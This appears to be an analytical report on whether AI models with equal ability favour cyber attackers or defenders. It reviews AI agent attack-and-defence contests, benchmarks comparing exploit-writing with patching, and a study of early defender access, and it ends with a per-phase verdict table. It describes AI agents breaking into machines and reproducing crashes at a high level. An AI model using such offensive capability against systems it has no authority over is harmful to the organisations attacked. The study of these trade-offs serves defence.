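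Until now such companies have often escaped attack because they weren't worth an expert's time. Suppose an attack costs €5,000 in labour and has a 2% chance of bringing in €100,000. The expected income is €2,000, so a rational criminal leaves the company alone. If a model cuts the cost to €500, the attack becomes profitable even though the company's defences haven't changed. Equal access to models doesn't help a company that never uses them, and Murphy and Stone expect many companies to invest only after serious damage.

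This is the most convincing version of the claim, although it is about unequal effort. Small companies get some protection from their suppliers. For example, a firm that keeps its email with a large cloud provider benefits from that provider's defences. Lohn suggests that small organisations might even become harder targets than large ones, because they have fewer systems to attack. But somebody would have to set up the defensive model for them, and many small companies have nobody to do it.

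### Attack and defence on the same machine

Arguments of this kind can't show which effect is larger, so several groups have set agents against each other. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests on the training site Hack The Box. In each 15-minute contest, two teams defended identical vulnerable Linux machines while trying to break into each other's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had the administrator's password for its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's address.

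The 23 contests gave 46 results for each role. The last column gives the p-value for the gap between each defensive measure and the attackers' 28.3%, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal.

| Result | Teams, of 46 | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
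| Defender also kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Defender also kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

By the first measure, defenders did clearly better. Their lead disappeared once services had to stay up, partly because the defending agents changed settings unrelated to the flaws.

Mayoral-Vilches later described the result as "an equilibrium" between the two sides, but the data don't show that. The p-value of 0.81 means only that the test found no significant difference between the two rates, and a sample of 23 contests can miss a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between 28.3% and 23.9% runs from 13.6 points in the defenders' favour to 22.3 points in the attackers'. Detecting a true gap of 4.3 points four times out of five would take roughly 800 contests.

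Mayoral-Vilches also writes that defenders patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, but that figure is the share of teams that fixed at least one. The share of vulnerabilities they fixed is unknown because Hack The Box doesn't publish a list of the vulnerabilities on each machine.

The attack and defence scores aren't comparable either. Thirteen attacks succeeded, so 33 of the 46 machines (72%) stayed free of intruders, but only seven teams met the strictest test of defence. A team that kept its services up and its opponent out still failed that test if it hadn't patched anything. A machine's owner would care more about the 72%, although weak attacks account for much of it. Twelve contests ended in draws, and only three of the eleven victories came from capturing the files planted as proof of a break-in.

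The time limit probably hurt the attackers more than the defenders, since attackers had several steps to complete. People also stepped in to redirect stuck agents, and the contests covered only Linux machines and one model from 2025. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used on both sides, and their paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it.

The 2026 network tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues lasted hours. Attackers achieved 41 to 100% of their goals on networks without active defenders, and usually less on defended ones. With Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides, the defender kept the attacker out of the military network but not the company one, so an equal model didn't guarantee either outcome. Every successful move from one machine to another relied on passwords or other credentials, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that monitoring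 mattered most. But the setup favoured the defender, which had a head start and the administrators' passwords.

### Attack and repair on the same flaws

Other tests compare AI attack and defence without pitting them against each other. Heldt and colleagues gave three agent systems the same 209 published memory flaws and a description of the crash each flaw causes. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the crash, and a repair succeeded if the patched program still built and the crash was gone.

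| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 points |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 points |

Two of the three did better at attack, and the third did better at repair by a margin small enough to be chance. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex ran on the same agent software, so they offer the closest comparison here between a stronger and a weaker model. The stronger one succeeded in 40 more attacks but only three more repairs. This supports the parity claim, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

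The type of flaw made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired only 11 of them.

Heldt and colleagues also tested seven systems on five pieces of software whose flaws had no public solutions, so the systems could not have memorised the answers. Four systems scored higher at attack and three at repair. Those three scored 0.20 to 0.23 out of 1 at repair, no better than some of the other four. They scored higher at repair only because their attack scores were so low, below 0.14, which may be partly because some models refuse such tasks. No system averaged more than 0.32 at repair. In two separate sets of cryptographic tasks, however, repair scores were higher than attack scores.

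Defenders' knowledge of their own code helped in some cases. Telling the agents where in the source code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two.

A repair score is harder to trust than an attack score. *CWE-bench* (2026) calls an attack's success "self-certifying", because a working exploit shows that the attack succeeded, whereas a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong, like the patch for the picture program. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that models improved much faster at making the symptom disappear than at writing patches that passed tests of what the developers intended. Heldt and colleagues checked for this problem by trying further exploits after the first had stopped working. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 checks (18%), although some of the 524 checks examined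 unfinished repairs.

The gap between attack and repair may therefore be wider than the table shows. But reproducing a crash is much easier than taking over a computer, so the attack scores also overstate AI's ability to attack. Neither score includes the time maintainers need to review the patch or users need to install it.

### Why equal models don't make equal opponents

Attackers and defenders can differ in which models they can get, what they can spend, how well they use a model and what they let it do, but the parity claim assumes that only the models matter.

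In spring 2026, only selected defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview, which was better at writing exploits than the strongest public models. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reports that it scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a US government test of writing exploits, while the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1. Such a lead may not last. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that once a field nears a performance ceiling, the leader's advantage disappears, and the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

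Money matters because running the best models for longer costs more. CNAS lists the growing cost of running the most capable models as one of the developments that may favour attackers. The effect could depend on whether the target can outspend its attacker, as a bank can against a small gang but a school can't against a foreign intelligence service.

Skill in setting up a model can matter more than the choice of model. In triage tests by Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 missed 3% of attack alerts in one set-up and 70% in another. An organisation without anyone to choose and test the set-up may get poor results even from a good model.

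**Permission** gives attackers their clearest advantage, since a criminal can let an agent act without asking anyone. In the wholesaler's containment example, with a model judging the alert, waiting for the manager's permission took longer than all the other steps together.

Defenders can change some of these conditions themselves. Managers can delegate authority, but they cannot decide which models criminals can get.

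### Early access for defenders

AI developers can make access unequal by giving defenders a new model first. This gives them time to find and fix flaws before attackers get a model of similar ability. Project Glasswing is the main example, and Mosk's study is the first to compare companies that had early access with those that did not.

Mosk examined the public vulnerability records of 13 large US organisations with access to an Anthropic model and compared them mainly with Chinese and Russian technology firms. Anthropic's rules barred those firms from all its models, so they could not join later. Relative to the excluded firms, the 13 organisations more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they published, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. High-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150%. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month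 of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

Mosk concludes that defenders found and fixed more flaws before attackers exploited them. The fall in the share of published vulnerabilities that were exploited is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the number exploited did not change. If a company publishes 1,000 vulnerabilities and attackers use 14, the share is 1.4%. If it then publishes 2,300 and attackers still use 14, the share falls to 0.6%. The study does suggest that publishing the extra flaws did not give attackers more to exploit, which was a real danger, but it does not show that early access prevented attacks.

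Mosk acknowledges other weaknesses in the comparison. Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. A second comparison, with large firms outside China, gave similar results but had to stop before June, when Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. The data also cover when makers fixed flaws but not when users installed the fixes.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly users install fixes. Suppose attackers get an equal model six months after defenders do. The maker takes two weeks to fix each flaw, and users then install the fix at Verizon's median of 43 days. On the exponential curve used earlier, nine in ten machines have the fix about 143 days after its release, or 157 days after the flaw is found. Any flaw that defenders find after the first three and a half weeks would therefore still be open on more than a tenth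 of machines when attackers get the model. Software that updates itself, such as a browser, would do much better.

Critics also object to who gets the time. Mosk warns that restricted release creates a gap in software security between firms in different countries. Independent researchers had no access either, although they find many flaws in other companies' products. After the launch, the average researcher who had worked only on participants' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. That may benefit those firms. But researchers who search for rewards can't replace a security team, and the organisations that Murphy and Stone worry about don't write the software they run, so they benefit only when they install their suppliers' fixes.

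Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld the details of its findings. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how far defenders' lead has reduced the danger, but publishing them before users have the fix would help attackers. Before releasing a model of the same strength to everyone, developers could at least publish how many reported flaws have a fix and how many machines have installed it.

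### Verdict for each phase

| Phase | Does parity favour attackers? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | No, where makers search their own code first. Probably yes, for many volunteer projects | Makers can act on what a model finds, but volunteers lack time to check the reports |
| Writing fixes | Probably, by a varying margin | Most tested systems did better at attack than repair, but not all, and makers know their own code |
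| Installing fixes | Yes | A model can build an exploit within days or hours, while testing, approval and forgotten machines still delay the fix |
| Detecting intrusions | Not enough evidence | Single runs with the same model on both sides gave very different detection times |
| Triaging alerts | Not enough evidence | The published tests replay recorded or staged attacks, so the attacker never adapts to the model doing the triage |
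| Containing intrusions | Yes, where a person must approve each step. No, where software may isolate an ordinary computer at once | The time saved on judging an alert is lost again in waiting for approval |
| Evicting intruders | Not enough evidence | Models find many footholds but miss some, and the tests did not include an intruder who reacted |
| Restoring systems | Hardly applies | Backups and copying speed set the pace, whichever models the two sides use |
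| Reconstructing attacks | Not enough evidence | Missing logs limit any investigator, but the tests did not include a model trying to hide its own traces |

Tests so far have not put an intruder who tries to stay unnoticed against a triage model that must also handle a realistic number of harmless alerts. Such a test would have to run the same model on both sides, vary the defender's permission to act, and count the machines lost and the hours of interrupted work. It would also need several hundred runs, because with 23 runs a large advantage for either side could look like a draw.
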